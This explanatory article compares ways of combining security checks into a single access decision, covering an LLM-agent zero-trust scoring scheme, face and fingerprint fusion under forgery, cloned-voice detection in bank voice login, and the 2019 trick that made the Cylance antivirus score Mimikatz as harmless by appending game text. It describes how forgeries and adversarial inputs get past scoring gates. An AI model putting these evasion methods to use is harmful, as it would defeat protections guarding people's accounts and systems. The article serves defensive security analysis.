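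The accountant's laptop would not be vetoed, because a supporting agent handles patches. In the researchers' example of a compliant request, four agents respond with confidences of 0.95, 0.70, 0.95 and, for the device agent, 0.70. If the device agent's score is changed to zero and the other scores stay at 1.0, T is 2.60 ÷ 3.30, or 0.79. The laptop can then enter the low-sensitivity zone but not the high-sensitivity one. If the device agent's confidence in its zero score is only 0.30, T rises to 0.90 and the laptop can enter both. If the device agent doesn't respond, T is 1.0.

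The protection against silence applies only when every core agent is silent, so if the threat agent is down and the identity agent approves, the request still proceeds to the averaging step. The coordinating agent also chooses which core agents to consult, and in the compliant example it never called the certificate agent. Zabolotnii's rule is stricter because silence from any mandatory check stops the action.

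Roy and colleagues tested the system on 160 synthetic requests, half of which it should have allowed. It decided 95.0% of them correctly, admitting three that it should have refused (about 4% of the unsafe requests) and refusing five that it should have admitted (about 6% of the safe ones). The percentages are approximate because the published counts add up to 78 unsafe and 82 safe requests instead of 80 of each. An ordinary program that applied the same policies as if-then rules made no mistakes. It took less than a millisecond on a request, compared with 46 seconds for the core agents and 134 seconds when a request went through both groups of agents. The agents ran without graphics processors, which probably explains much of the delay.

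The comparison favours the ordinary program, because the unsafe requests had faults that a rule could specify in advance. The researchers' argument for AI agents rests partly on threats that no rule anticipates, but the test included no such threats. The researchers also did not compare the hybrid with a pure score or a pure set of vetoes, so the 95% is little evidence of how well the combining rule works. All the agents used the same language model, Llama 3.1, so a single misleading input might cause several of them to fail together. The researchers did not test such attacks.

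### Moving the threshold

The simplest arrangement is a fixed threshold for each zone, but some designs for trust scores use a *dynamic threshold*, which changes with conditions such as the current level of threat. The accountant's unpatched laptop, which scores 0.80, might pass on a quiet day when the threshold is 0.75 and fail during an attack when it rises to 0.85. Raising the threshold makes the whole network stricter within moments, without anyone having to rewrite a rule.

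But the higher threshold would also shut out a colleague with a patched laptop who is working from an unfamiliar town, because that person would score 0.84 with the weights above. If the attackers are exploiting a missing patch, a criterion that requires the patch blocks the exposed laptops without shutting out the traveller.

Moving the threshold also changes which checks can block a request on their own. At 0.85, a zero on any of the four checks is enough to block it, while at 0.75 only a zero on identity is. An administrator who lowers the threshold to reduce complaints may not notice that the other three checks have lost this power. The system may also count evidence twice if the same alert both lowers a user's score and raises the threshold it must reach.

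Dynamic thresholds therefore seem most useful for deciding how much proof of identity to demand, while the condition of the laptop stays a fixed requirement. Either kind of threshold can check only the requests that reach the gate. In Help Net Security's *19 ways to build zero trust*, Brian Soby, chief technology officer of the security company AppOmni, points out that online applications have their own settings for who may enter. He says leaving these settings out of zero-trust plans has led to numerous data breaches.

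## Face and fingerprint systems when one trait is forged

A biometric system stores a sample of each user's face or fingerprint as a *template*. When someone claims to be that user, a *matcher* program compares a new sample with the template and returns a match score, which is higher the more alike the two are. Genuine users don't always score well, because the light changes or the finger lands at a different angle. Many systems therefore combine match scores from two traits, a method called *fusion*.

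The simplest fusion rules add or multiply the scores. A weighted sum can give more influence to the more accurate matcher. The *likelihood-ratio* rule compares how common each score is among genuine users and among impostors. If a face score is ten times as common among genuine users as among impostors, and a fingerprint score is three times as common, multiplying the two gives a combined ratio of 30. Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues note in *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems* that this rule gives the fewest false refusals for any chosen rate of false approvals, provided the designer knows exactly how the scores are distributed.

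One good forgery may be enough to fool a system that adds face and fingerprint scores, because addition is a compensatory rule, in which a high score on one trait can offset a low score on the other. Lecture slides by Kittler nevertheless list resilience to *spoofing*, the use of forged traits, among the reasons for using several traits. The argument was that an impostor would have to forge all of them. Akhtar (2012), in *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Cagliari, found that this belief rested only on intuition, reinforced by the better accuracy of combined systems.

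### The trade-off in numbers

Suppose the two matchers' scores are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for impostors and 2 for genuine users. The designer wants the system to admit only 1% of impostors.

If the gate adds the scores, an impostor's total has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √2, or 1.414. One value in 100 lies more than 2.326 standard deviations above the mean, so the threshold is 2.326 × 1.414, or 3.29. A genuine user's total has a mean of 4, which is 0.71, or 0.50 standard deviations, above the threshold, so the gate rejects 31% of genuine users.

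If each trait must pass separately, each check can admit 10% of impostors, because 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. That puts each threshold at 1.28. A genuine user passes one check with probability 0.764 and both with probability 0.764², or 0.583, so the gate refuses 42% of genuine users.

Separate thresholds do worse here because they discard information. A genuine user who scores 1.2 and 3.5 narrowly fails one check, and the excellent result on the other doesn't help. An impostor who scores 1.3 on both gets in, although two marginal scores are weak evidence. Adding the scores correctly accepts the genuine user and rejects the impostor. In this example, the sum also makes the same decisions as the likelihood-ratio rule, because the logarithm of the ratio for a score x is 2x − 2 and the two logarithms add up to twice the total score, minus 4. No rule can do better against impostors who present their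 own face and finger.

Suppose an attacker copies one trait perfectly. The copied trait's score has a mean of 2, like a genuine user's, while the score for the attacker's own trait still has a mean of 0. The total score then has a mean of 2, which is 1.29 (0.91 standard deviations) below the threshold, so 18% of attackers get in. If each trait must pass its own threshold, the copy passes with probability 0.764 and the attacker's own trait with probability 0.10, so 7.6% get in.

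| Rule | Genuine users refused | Ordinary impostors admitted | Attackers with one perfect copy admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one trait, which the attacker copies | 63% | 1% | 37% |
| Sum, threshold 3.29 | 31% | 1% | 18% |
| Two thresholds of 1.28 | 42% | 1% | 7.6% |
| Sum, threshold 3.70 | 42% | 0.44% | 11% |

With separate thresholds, an attacker who forges one trait perfectly still succeeds at most 10% of the time, because the check on the other trait wrongly passes only 10% of impostors. Adding the scores sets no such limit. If a copy scores 4, a level that about one genuine sample in 44 reaches, the attacker needs only −0.71 on the other trait, and 76% of impostors score at least that.

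In the last row of the table, the sum's threshold is high enough that both rules refuse the same share of genuine users. The sum then admits fewer ordinary impostors than separate thresholds do, but more forgers. Separate thresholds admit fewer impostors overall if more than about 13% of impostors bring a perfect copy. The choice therefore depends partly on how common forgery is, which designers seldom know.

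### Simulated forgeries, 2009 and 2010

*Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks* (Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju, 2009) examines what happens when an attacker forges one trait, and proposes two fusion rules to resist such attacks. A companion paper in Portuguese, *Uma Nova Abordagem Robusta de Fusão Biométrica* (Ling, Rodrigues and Lee, 2009), describes tests of these rules. The researchers randomly paired people from a fingerprint collection with people from a face collection, then trained the rules on 40 of these invented users and tested them on 60 others. They simulated a forged face by combining an impostor's own fingerprint with a real image of the victim's face, without making any fakes.

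With thresholds that admitted 0.1% of ordinary impostors, the likelihood-ratio rule admitted 42.99% of impostors with a forged face, although it had been one of the two most accurate rules without forgery. Of the two new rules, the one that used fuzzy logic to apply rules of thumb admitted 4.71%, and the extended likelihood ratio admitted 4.33%. Ling and colleagues found that the new rules were somewhat less accurate when no trait was forged.

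The extended rule assumes that some impostors bring forgeries. In a simplified version, a fraction r of impostors copy one trait perfectly, and they choose either trait equally often. If A and B are the ordinary likelihood ratios for the two traits, the combined ratio becomes:

A × B ÷ (1 − r + r(A + B)/2)

Suppose r is 1%, the face ratio is 100,000 and the fingerprint ratio is 0.01. The ordinary rule multiplies the two ratios to get 1,000, but the extended rule gives about 2, because a very good face match with a poor fingerprint match is what a forger would present. For a user with a ratio of 100 on both traits, the ordinary rule gives 10,000 and the extended rule gives about 5,000. The extended rule still combines scores, but it limits how far one very good score can offset a bad one.

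In *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju (2010) found that false approvals rose dramatically when an attacker forged either the face or the fingerprint. They pointed out that a second trait also gives an intruder another sensor to attack. In *Multimodal fusion vulnerability to non-zero effort (spoof) imposters*, Johnson, Tan and Schuckers (2010) extended the question to systems that use face, iris and fingerprint. According to Akhtar, they showed that forging one of the three traits could be enough to fool such a system. They also introduced a separate error rate for forgeries and suggested setting the threshold where this rate equals the rate of false refusals.

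Resistance to forgery still has to be measured separately, because tests with ordinary impostors don't measure it. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security*, documentation for phone makers, warns that the rate of false approvals for random inputs doesn't show how well a system withstands targeted attacks. Android therefore also uses spoofing tests to classify biometric sensors.

### Tests with real fakes

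Most of these early results rested on the assumption that a fake scores exactly like the real trait. Akhtar and colleagues relaxed this assumption in a simulation based on match scores from 517 people, gradually moving the fake's score distribution from the impostors' towards the genuine users'. In one system set to admit 1% of ordinary impostors, more than half of attackers with a fake fingerprint got in once the fake's distribution had moved just over 15% of the way. So even a poor copy could be dangerous, but the researchers still had to measure how real fakes score.

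For his thesis, Akhtar used fake fingers that the Cagliari group had made by pressing real fingers into a mould and filling the mould with silicone, latex, gelatin or alginate. The fake faces were photographs on paper or a laptop screen. As in the earlier work, he randomly paired faces with fingerprints, and averaged the results over 25 runs. The next table gives the results for latex fingers and for photographs taken in conditions similar to a real login. Every rule had a threshold chosen to admit 1% of ordinary impostors.

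| Rule | Genuine users refused | Fake face admitted | Fake finger admitted | Both fakes admitted | Prediction for a perfect finger copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 17.4% | 15.6% | 28.4% | 46.0% | 69.0% |
| Product | 5.2% | 1.9% | 63.2% | 66.6% | 94.4% |
| Likelihood ratio | 5.5% | 1.2% | 64.9% | 66.4% | 95.2% |
| Extended likelihood ratio | 5.6% | 1.2% | 64.7% | 66.0% | 94.9% |

The fingerprint matcher was much more accurate than the face matcher, so the likelihood-ratio rule relied mainly on fingerprints. A fake face was almost useless against this rule, but a latex finger succeeded about two times in three, and adding a fake face barely improved the attacker's chances. The plain sum rule gave the face more influence and stopped more latex fingers, but it also rejected three times as many genuine users. The most accurate check can therefore be the most dangerous one to forge, because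 a good fusion rule gives it the most influence.

The perfect-copy assumption greatly overestimated the risk from fake fingers. The likelihood-ratio rule admitted 21% of attacks with silicone fingers, instead of the predicted 97%. The assumption was nearly right for photographs that resembled the template, because a screen or printout introduces few errors that affect a face matcher. It was wrong for personal photographs that an attacker might find online, which succeeded against the sum only 1.7% of the time, compared with a predicted 21%. Biggio, Akhtar and colleagues (2012), in *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks*, likewise concluded that an actual fake of one trait can be enough to fool a system, but that the perfect-copy assumption can be too pessimistic.

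The extended likelihood-ratio rule gave almost no protection against latex fingers. Akhtar blames the rule's assumption that forgeries are perfect copies, but its settings may matter as much. He kept the values from 2009, which treat fingerprints as hard to forge and imply that only about 0.13% of impostors successfully forge the fingerprint alone. With those values, the rule would discount an excellent fingerprint match very little.

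Using two traits still helped. In Akhtar's tests with silicone fingers and photographs, an attacker who forged both traits had less chance against the combined system than against either matcher alone. The victims in the fingerprint tests had helped make the moulds, which a thief could not normally arrange. Hariri and Shokouhi (2011), in *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems*, also found in simulations that combined systems were generally more robust than single matchers, although forgery weakened them considerably. But when Gomez-Barrero, Galbally and colleagues tested a face and iris system against indirect attacks, which target the system behind the sensor, it was highly vulnerable under every fusion rule they tried.

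### The 2016 model and "secure" fusion

Making enough fakes to test every design is slow, so the Cagliari group looked for a better way to simulate them. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, represent a fake's score as a mixture:

fake score = a × genuine score + (1 − a) × impostor score

The value of *a* varies between 0 and 1 from one attempt to the next, because the same method produces both good and bad fakes. Its average shows how close a kind of fake comes to the real trait. For fingerprints, the average was 0.08 for the weakest fake fingers and 0.40 for latex ones. For faces, it was 0.38 for masks and personal photographs and 0.91 for the best photographs. The same kind of fake gave similar values with different sensors and matchers, so a designer can estimate its effect on a new system without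 making any fakes.

The researchers tested the model on newer collections of fake fingers and faces. Its predicted ranges covered nearly all the results, but this was an easy test because the ranges included every strength of attack from useless to perfect. They also compared ten fusion rules, each set to refuse 2% of genuine users, and the next table shows seven of them. In the last column, half of the impostors bring no fake, a quarter bring a fake finger and a quarter a fake face.

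| Rule | Ordinary impostors admitted | Fake finger admitted | Fake face admitted | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.0% | 23.2% | 15.3% | 9.6% |
| Product | 0.0% | 23.4% | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| Minimum | 3.8% | 53.5% | 9.3% | 17.6% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.0% | 37.8% | 3.1% | 10.2% |
| Extended likelihood ratio | 0.4% | 49.8% | 4.0% | 13.7% |
| Likelihood ratio using the 2016 model | 0.1% | 31.9% | 3.3% | 8.8% |
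| Classifier trained on simulated fakes | 0.0% | 17.9% | 19.1% | 9.3% |

The last three rows are examples of "secure" fusion rules, which are designed with forgeries in mind. They accept a narrower range of score combinations, close to those that genuine users usually produce. At a fixed rate of false refusals, this tends to let in more ordinary impostors. The extended likelihood ratio admitted more ordinary impostors than the standard version, and more fake fingers too. Replacing its perfect copies with the model's more realistic fakes cut the share of fake fingers admitted from 49.8% to 31.9%. The trained classifier did best against fake fingers and worst against fake faces, while the plain product had the lowest average. Standard deviations between runs were 12 to 28 percentage points for fake fingers, so the ranking of the better rules is uncertain.

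The minimum, which gives each trait a veto at the same threshold, did worst overall. Biggio and colleagues explain that a rule requiring both scores to be high must use a low threshold to refuse only 2% of genuine users. The invented example shows the same effect. At 2% false refusals, separate thresholds admit 39% of ordinary impostors and the sum admits 22%. But separate thresholds still admit fewer forgers than the sum, 62% compared with 74%, so the low threshold does not fully explain the minimum's poor result against fake fingers. The minimum probably also did badly because it applied one threshold to two matchers with different accuracy and score distributions. The researchers did not test a veto with a separate threshold for each matcher, so their result doesn't settle whether vetoes are worse.

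### Liveness checks and the order of testing

Fusion can also include a *liveness* score, which estimates whether a sample comes from a living person. Systems usually reject suspected fakes before matching, which gives the liveness check a veto. This increases false refusals. Akhtar and colleagues cited an average error rate of about 15% for the fingerprint liveness detectors of the time.

*Robust multimodal face and fingerprint fusion in the presence of spoofing attacks* (Wild, Radu and colleagues, 2016) instead combines liveness and match scores from several fingers and a face. Its method finds the median score, discards any score too far from it and averages the rest. If an attacker forges one finger out of several, the method discards that finger's unusually high score. This works only when forgeries affect fewer than half of the scores. If two of three checks return 0.99 because of forgeries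 and the third returns 0.30, the median is 0.99 and the method may discard the only correct warning. With just two match scores, the median is the same as the mean.

A *parallel* system always checks both traits, while a *serial* one starts with one trait and may decide without the other. *Evaluation of serial and parallel multibiometric system under spoofing attacks* reports tests of both using actual forgeries of faces and fingers. A single forged trait could defeat either system, but the serial one could offer a good balance of accuracy, speed and robustness.

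The risk in a serial system depends on whether the first check can admit someone on its own. If it can only refuse early, the result is the same as with two separate thresholds, and a failed match on the unforged trait still blocks entry. In the invented example, only one ordinary impostor in 1,000 scores above 3.09 on the first check, but 14% of perfect copies do. If a score above 3.09 is enough for entry, those attackers get in without presenting the second trait.

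### Fusion in 2025 and 2026

*Flexibility Has a Price* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines systems in which users don't have to present every trait. It treats each accepted combination of traits as a separate way in. Three traits give seven combinations, from a single trait to all three. An impostor needs only one combination to work, so this is an "any may pass" rule even if each combination has a strict threshold. In tests with face, iris and hand, the weakest combination had an impostor risk of 1.21%, but allowing all seven raised the risk to 4.42%. In a smaller system with face and voice, the increase was much smaller, and the data included too few people to establish it statistically.

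An impostor can also exploit missing traits without forging anything. Some likelihood-ratio systems treat a missing trait as neutral, so a user with an injured finger can still get in. According to Wang and colleagues, Murakami and colleagues identified an attack in which an impostor presents only the traits that count in his favour. In the invented example, an impostor who could do this perfectly would get in about 2.6% of the time instead of 1%. Wang and colleagues propose keeping the total risk below a target by jointly choosing the allowed combinations of traits, the threshold for each combination and the number of attempts.

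Other recent work tries to detect the fake itself. Voice researchers combine a speaker matcher with a separate fake-speech detector, as in *Investigating the Potential of Multi-Stage Score Fusion in Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification* (2025). For faces, *FMA-Net* (2026) addresses attackers who use publicly available pictures to make photographs, videos or masks. Detectors can compare colour images with depth, infrared and thermal ones, but many devices lack the extra sensors, so FMA-Net uses AI to estimate the missing images from the colour image. This may help a detector find signs of a fake, but a fake that looks real in the colour image could also distort the estimated images.

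## Voice login: confirming the speaker and detecting fake speech

Banks and call centres use voice recognition to check who is calling. A *speaker matcher* compares the caller's voice with earlier recordings of the customer. Because software can now imitate a particular person's voice, these systems also need a *fake-speech detector*, which looks for traces the software leaves in the sound.

The two voice checks test separate requirements, unlike a face and a fingerprint, which are both evidence of who someone is. The matcher tells the right speaker from the wrong one, and the detector tells human speech from fake speech. Zhang, Zhu and Duan (2022), in *A Probabilistic Fusion Framework for Spoofing Aware Speaker Verification*, tested each check on both tasks. ECAPA-TDNN, a leading matcher at the time, had an error rate of 1.6% against wrong speakers and 31% against fakes. AASIST, a leading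 detector, had an error rate of 0.7% against fakes but 49% against wrong speakers, which is about as good as guessing, because a wrong speaker is still human. These are *equal error rates*, measured at the threshold where the share of right speakers refused equals the share of unwanted callers admitted.

A good clone can even score higher than the customer's real voice. *Investigating the Potential of Multi-Stage Score Fusion in Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification* reports an equal error rate of 61% for the matcher on one of the 13 kinds of fake speech in the same test data. A rate above 50% means the fakes tended to score higher than the real speakers. So a very high voice score does not justify dismissing a warning from the detector.

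### Adding scores on different scales

The SASV (spoofing-aware speaker verification) challenge, a 2022 research competition, asked teams to build systems that admit the right speaker and refuse both strangers and fakes. The organisers supplied a matcher, a detector and a baseline system that added the two scores. Zhang and colleagues measured an error rate of 19.3% for this baseline, not much better than 23.8% for the matcher alone or 24.4% for the detector alone.

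Wu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification by Multi-Level Fusion*, found that the voice scores ran from −1 to 1 and the detector's from −20 to 15. If a stranger scores 0.1 on voice and 10 on the detector, while the customer, on a poor line, scores 0.8 and 6, the stranger's total is 10.1 and the customer's is 6.8. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the detector dominated the sum. The baseline caught fakes exactly as well as the detector alone, but its error rate against wrong speakers was 35%.

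They then changed the baseline one step at a time. "Mapped" scores in the table have gone through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

| How the two scores are combined | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Raw scores, added | 19.31% |
| Raw scores, multiplied | 2.89% |
| Mapped scores, added | 2.45% |
| Mapped scores, multiplied | 1.94% |
| Mapped and multiplied, with part of the detector retrained for the joint task | 1.53% |

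Either mapping the scores or multiplying them removes most of the error. Mapping brings the scores to similar scales, and multiplication makes the scales irrelevant, since doubling every detector score doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. But multiplying raw scores is risky because two negative scores give a positive product, so a clumsy fake of the wrong person's voice could pass. Multiplying mapped scores avoids this and fits the task, because the caller has to be both the right speaker and human.

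However, the mapped scores are not true probabilities. The sigmoid turns the best possible voice score, 1, into only 0.73. It is sounder to convert each score into the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio, or *log-likelihood ratio*, which is zero when the score favours neither side. A value of 2.3 means the score is about 10 times as likely if the speaker is the right person than if it is someone else, and −2.3 means the reverse.

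*Calibration* makes this conversion, usually by multiplying each score by one constant and adding another, both fitted to recordings whose origin is known. In *Revisiting and Improving Scoring Fusion for Spoofing-aware Speaker Verification*, Wang, Kinnunen and colleagues (2024) calibrated the two scores before adding them. In their runs, the error rate of the SASV baseline fell from 20.5% to 2.7%.

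### The rule with the lowest expected cost

Calibrating the scores does not determine how to combine them. Let R, W and F be the shares of calls that come from the right speaker, a wrong speaker and a fake. The gate can make three kinds of mistake. Let Cr be the penalty for refusing the right speaker, Cw the penalty for admitting a wrong speaker and Cf the penalty for admitting a fake.

For any particular recording, the gate should admit the caller if refusing has the higher expected cost:

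Cr × P(right) > Cw × P(wrong) + Cf × P(fake)

By Bayes' rule, the probability of each source is proportional to its share of calls multiplied by how likely it is to produce this recording. Let v be the log-likelihood ratio of the right speaker against a wrong speaker, and h that of the right speaker against a fake. Dividing both sides by the likelihood for the right speaker gives:

Cr × R > Cw × W × exp(−v) + Cf × F × exp(−h)

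If the three mistakes are equally costly, only the shares remain. Let r be the fraction of fakes among unwanted calls, F ÷ (W + F). Dividing by W + F and taking minus the logarithm turns the rule into a score and a threshold:

S = −log[(1 − r) × exp(−v) + r × exp(−h)]

The gate admits the caller if S exceeds log((W + F) ÷ R). This threshold is zero when half of all calls come from the right speaker. If the costs are unequal, the first term is multiplied by Cw ÷ Cr and the second by Cf ÷ Cr.

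Wang and colleagues published this formula in 2024. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) gives the version with costs. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches the equal-cost formula from a single network that scores all three sources. If the ratios, shares and costs are right, no other rule has a lower expected cost.

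The rule is not linear because either fault alone is enough to reject a caller, so the gate has to add the probabilities of the two faults. Adding v and h multiplies those probabilities instead. Wang and colleagues show that a gate based on the sum admits a caller when P(right)² is greater than P(wrong) × P(fake). In their example, a recording has a 30% chance of coming from the right speaker, 65% from a wrong speaker and 5% from a fake. The square is 0.09, but the small chance of a fake makes the product only 0.0325, so the gate admits a caller who is probably the wrong speaker.

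Adding log-likelihood ratios was correct for two independent traits without forgery because both ratios compared the same two possibilities. Here v and h compare the right speaker with different alternatives, so that reasoning doesn't justify adding them.

### A soft minimum

Suppose a cloned voice scores 8 on the speaker check and −2 on the fake-speech detector, and r is one half. Their average is 3, so averaging would accept the clone at a threshold of zero. In the formula, exp(−8) is 0.0003 and exp(2) is 7.39. Half their sum is 3.69, and the negative natural logarithm of that is about −1.3, so the gate rejects the clone.

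Raising the voice score v even to 80 would leave S at −1.3, because the term exp(−v) is already only 0.0003 and can only shrink towards zero. S can never exceed h + log(1 ÷ r), which is h + 0.69 when r is one half, and the voice score sets a similar ceiling. S also never falls below the lower of the two scores. It therefore behaves like a minimum with a rounded corner, or *soft minimum*.

The next table compares this rule with an average and with two separate vetoes. Half of the calls come from the right speaker, a quarter from wrong speakers and a quarter from fakes. Every threshold is zero.

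| Voice score | Detector score | Average | Two vetoes | Formula | Chance of the right speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −2 | 3.0, admit | Refuse | −1.3, refuse | 21% |
| 5 | −0.3 | 2.35, admit | Refuse | 0.39, admit | 60% |
| −0.3 | 5 | 2.35, admit | Refuse | 0.39, admit | 60% |
| −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2, refuse | Refuse | −0.2, refuse | 45% |

Only the formula admits exactly the callers who are more likely than not to be the right speaker. Moving the vetoes' thresholds cannot achieve this, because both would have to drop to −0.3 to admit the callers in the second and third rows, and that would also admit the caller in the last row.

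A scored gate therefore need not be compensatory in the way critics fear. In this one, a good score on one check can offset a small doubt on the other, but a bad enough score on either check stops the caller whatever the other score is. Zabolotnii's complaint that a satisfied condition excuses a violated one applies much more to the sum of the scores than to the soft minimum. The formula also derives the strength of each veto from the costs and shares, whereas a designer of fixed thresholds has to judge that strength separately.

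### The formula in tests

On the SASV data, Wang and colleagues obtained an error rate of 1.43% with the formula and 1.56% by adding the same calibrated log-likelihood ratios. Each figure is uncertain by about 0.23 percentage points, so the difference is too small to favor either method. Wang and colleagues suggest that the three kinds of recording in this test are easy enough to separate with a straight line.

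They did not directly compare the formula with two vetoes, but they report a tandem error rate, which describes a matcher and a detector that each have their own threshold. This rate was 2.10% for the raw scores and 1.68% for the log-likelihood ratios. It is calculated differently from the other rates, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that two vetoes would have made about a tenth as many errors as the raw sum and slightly more than the formula. The possible loss from a badly built score is therefore much larger than the gain from a good one.

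The advantage is clearer on ASVspoof 5, a larger and harder collection of real and fake speech from 2024. Kurnaz and colleagues used an error score that adds up the three kinds of mistake, weighted by how common and how harmful each is assumed to be. On the development set, replacing a linear combination with the formula cut this score from 0.721 to 0.366 and the equal error rate against fakes from 26.8% to 17.8%. The formula also gave better results with two other versions of the matcher and detector.

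They then trained the matcher's scoring, the detector and the calibration together instead of separately. On the evaluation set, with a stronger matcher and detector, the weighted error score fell from 0.251 to 0.196. Errors against fakes dropped from 11.9% to 7.6%, but errors against wrong speakers rose from 4.2% to 8.0%. The score weighted admitting fakes twice as heavily as admitting wrong speakers, which favored this trade-off. A bank more worried about relatives using a customer's account than about cloned voices would want different weights.

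The inputs to that system were imperfectly calibrated. On a standard measure of calibration, where lower is better, an uninformative check that always returns zero gets 1. The detector's raw scores got 7.1, which calibration reduced to 0.37. The voice scores got 0.86 before calibration and 0.83 after, not far from the value for the uninformative check, although Kurnaz and colleagues describe them as already relatively well calibrated.

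### Unseen attacks

The formula can refuse a fake only if at least one score is low, and new cloning methods may produce recordings that score well on both. In the SASV data, the fakes used for development came from different software than those in the final test. Zhang and colleagues calibrated the voice scores on development recordings in one of their five systems. That system had the lowest error rate of the five on the development set, 1.08%, and the highest in the final test, 2.70%. Its error rate against fakes tripled from 0.97% to 2.94%. They attribute this to the calibrator fitting the development recordings too closely.

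Error rates also differ widely between attacks, which an average does not show. In the tests by Kurnaz and colleagues, the jointly trained system had an equal error rate of 1.0% against one text-to-speech method and 24.2% against another. Joint training did not help against the second method, for which separately trained checks had an error rate of 23.5%. The jointly trained system had an error rate of 16.7% against a combination of two adversarial methods, which alter a recording to mislead the system.

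An attacker who knows which detector a bank uses can do even more damage. *WeDefense* (Zhang, Rohdin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a toolkit for detecting fake audio, reports that one detector had an error rate of 50.4% on ASVspoof 5 because some of the fakes were designed to defeat that type of detector.

### Calibration that drifts

A detector can rank recordings well even when its scores are systematically too high or too low. *QBFF* (2026), a paper on fake-speech detection, describes how to expose this by comparing the detector's weighted error rate at two thresholds. One is fixed in advance, as it must be in a working gate. The other is the best threshold, which researchers can find only after seeing the correct answers.

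In the *WeDefense* tests, the developers calibrated a strong detector on the ASVspoof 5 development set, where its detection cost at a fixed threshold was 0.047. On the evaluation set, which had different speakers and attacks, the cost was 0.224, nearly five times as high. Calibration still helped, since the uncalibrated cost was 0.417. A larger change, to a different collection of speech, did more harm. A detector trained on PartialSpoof had an error rate of 0.8% on that collection and 34.5% on ASVspoof 5.

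Suppose a new telephone line raises every detector score by 3. The clone in the earlier example then scores 8 and 1, S becomes 1.7, and the gate admits it. A veto with a threshold of zero would also admit the clone, so drift alone is not a reason to prefer vetoes. But a veto only needs the detector's scale to be right at the threshold, while the formula also uses each score's distance from that point.

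### A wrong guess about the number of attacks

The soft minimum also depends on r, the assumed fraction of fakes among unwanted calls. Wang and colleagues point out that r cannot be separated from the score. In ordinary speaker matching, the developer can supply a calibrated score and let each customer set a threshold, but here the developer needs an estimate of r to calculate the score.

If the estimate r is low, a high voice score can again make up for a poor detector score. With r at 1% instead of one half, the clone that scores 8 and −2 gets an S of 2.6, and the gate admits it. Admitting it is correct if only 1% of unwanted calls are fakes, because a caller with these scores then has a 93% chance of being the right speaker, but the chance is only 21% if half of unwanted calls are fakes. At r = 0, S equals the voice score and the detector has no effect.

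Weighting the errors by their costs can correct for this. If admitting a fake is 100 times as costly as refusing the customer, the detector's term is multiplied by 100 and S falls to −2.0, even with r at 1%. A bank that doesn't know its attack rate may know what a successful fraud would cost. It also has reason to expect more attacks than it has seen, because criminals are likely to repeat a method that works.

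Evidence is limited on how much a wrong r matters. In a simulation, Wang and colleagues found that the formula performed reasonably well with mistaken shares, but those shares still implied the true r of one half. Tan and colleagues varied r and found that when fakes made up only 0.5% of calls, using the correct shares instead of the default reduced the cost from 0.92 to 0.86. The difference became negligible when fakes were more common. However, they chose the best threshold for each condition afterwards, so they did not test a gate with a fixed threshold.

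Kurnaz and colleagues trained separate systems for different priorities. When they counted only accepted fakes and refused customers as mistakes, a system trained for that situation had an error score of 0.132, compared with 0.161 for one trained as if fakes did not matter. However, the system trained to treat all three mistakes equally was not the best when they tested it that way.

### Multi-stage fusion and newer detectors

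*Multi-stage fusion* combines the scores once and then feeds the result, often together with the original scores, into a second classifier. The 2025 paper *Investigating the Potential of Multi-Stage Score Fusion* reports a best error rate of 1.30% on the SASV data. The paper lists 1.71% for its baseline, a sum of scores, so the scores had probably been put on a common scale before they were added.

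Most of the improvement came from adding a third score, from a second fake-speech detector. A single stage with all three scores already achieved 1.38%. Six of the twelve two-stage versions did worse than the baseline. In 2022, Wu and colleagues had reached 0.97% on the same data with three matchers and three detectors, and 0.89% by combining their five best systems. Better and more varied checks seem to have helped more than combining scores in extra stages.

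Tan and colleagues' network scores the three sources separately, so an operator can change their assumed shares without retraining and can see whether the voice or signs of fakery caused a refusal. The system nearly halved the detection cost on SpoofCeleb, a collection of celebrity voices, from 0.238 to 0.130, but did no better than the existing systems on ASVspoof 5.

Fake-speech detectors have improved quickly. Reality Defender's entry in the 2024 ASVspoof 5 challenge had an error rate of 5.5%. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper on a commercial detector, cites a public leaderboard on which four other companies' products have rates between 0.38% and 0.79%, although the leaderboard may not use all of the challenge's recordings. Detectors this accurate should seldom score clear fakes near the threshold, so the choice of combining rule matters less for those fakes. The test set dates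 from 2024, however, and newer cloning software could change that. Imperfect calibration also still worsens results at this level. The ARCAS detector's detection cost on ASVspoof 5 was 0.0036 at the best threshold and 0.0064 at the fixed one.

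## The 2019 bypass of the Cylance antivirus

An antivirus program decides which files may run on a computer. Traditional programs block any file that contains a *signature*, a pattern from malicious software (malware) that analysts have already seen. Programs based on machine learning instead measure thousands of *features* of a file, such as the functions it uses and the text inside it, and a trained model turns them into one score. These programs can catch malware that nobody has seen before, but harmless-looking features may offset harmful ones in the score.

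On 18 July 2019, two researchers at Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, showed that they could make CylancePROTECT, a leading product of this kind, rate a hacking tool as harmless. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes the product's scale, which runs from −1000 for the most malicious files to +1000 for the most harmless. A slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, scored −852. When the researchers added text from a popular computer game to the file, its score rose to +999. The file still contained everything that had made it look dangerous, but the model gave the game's text more weight.

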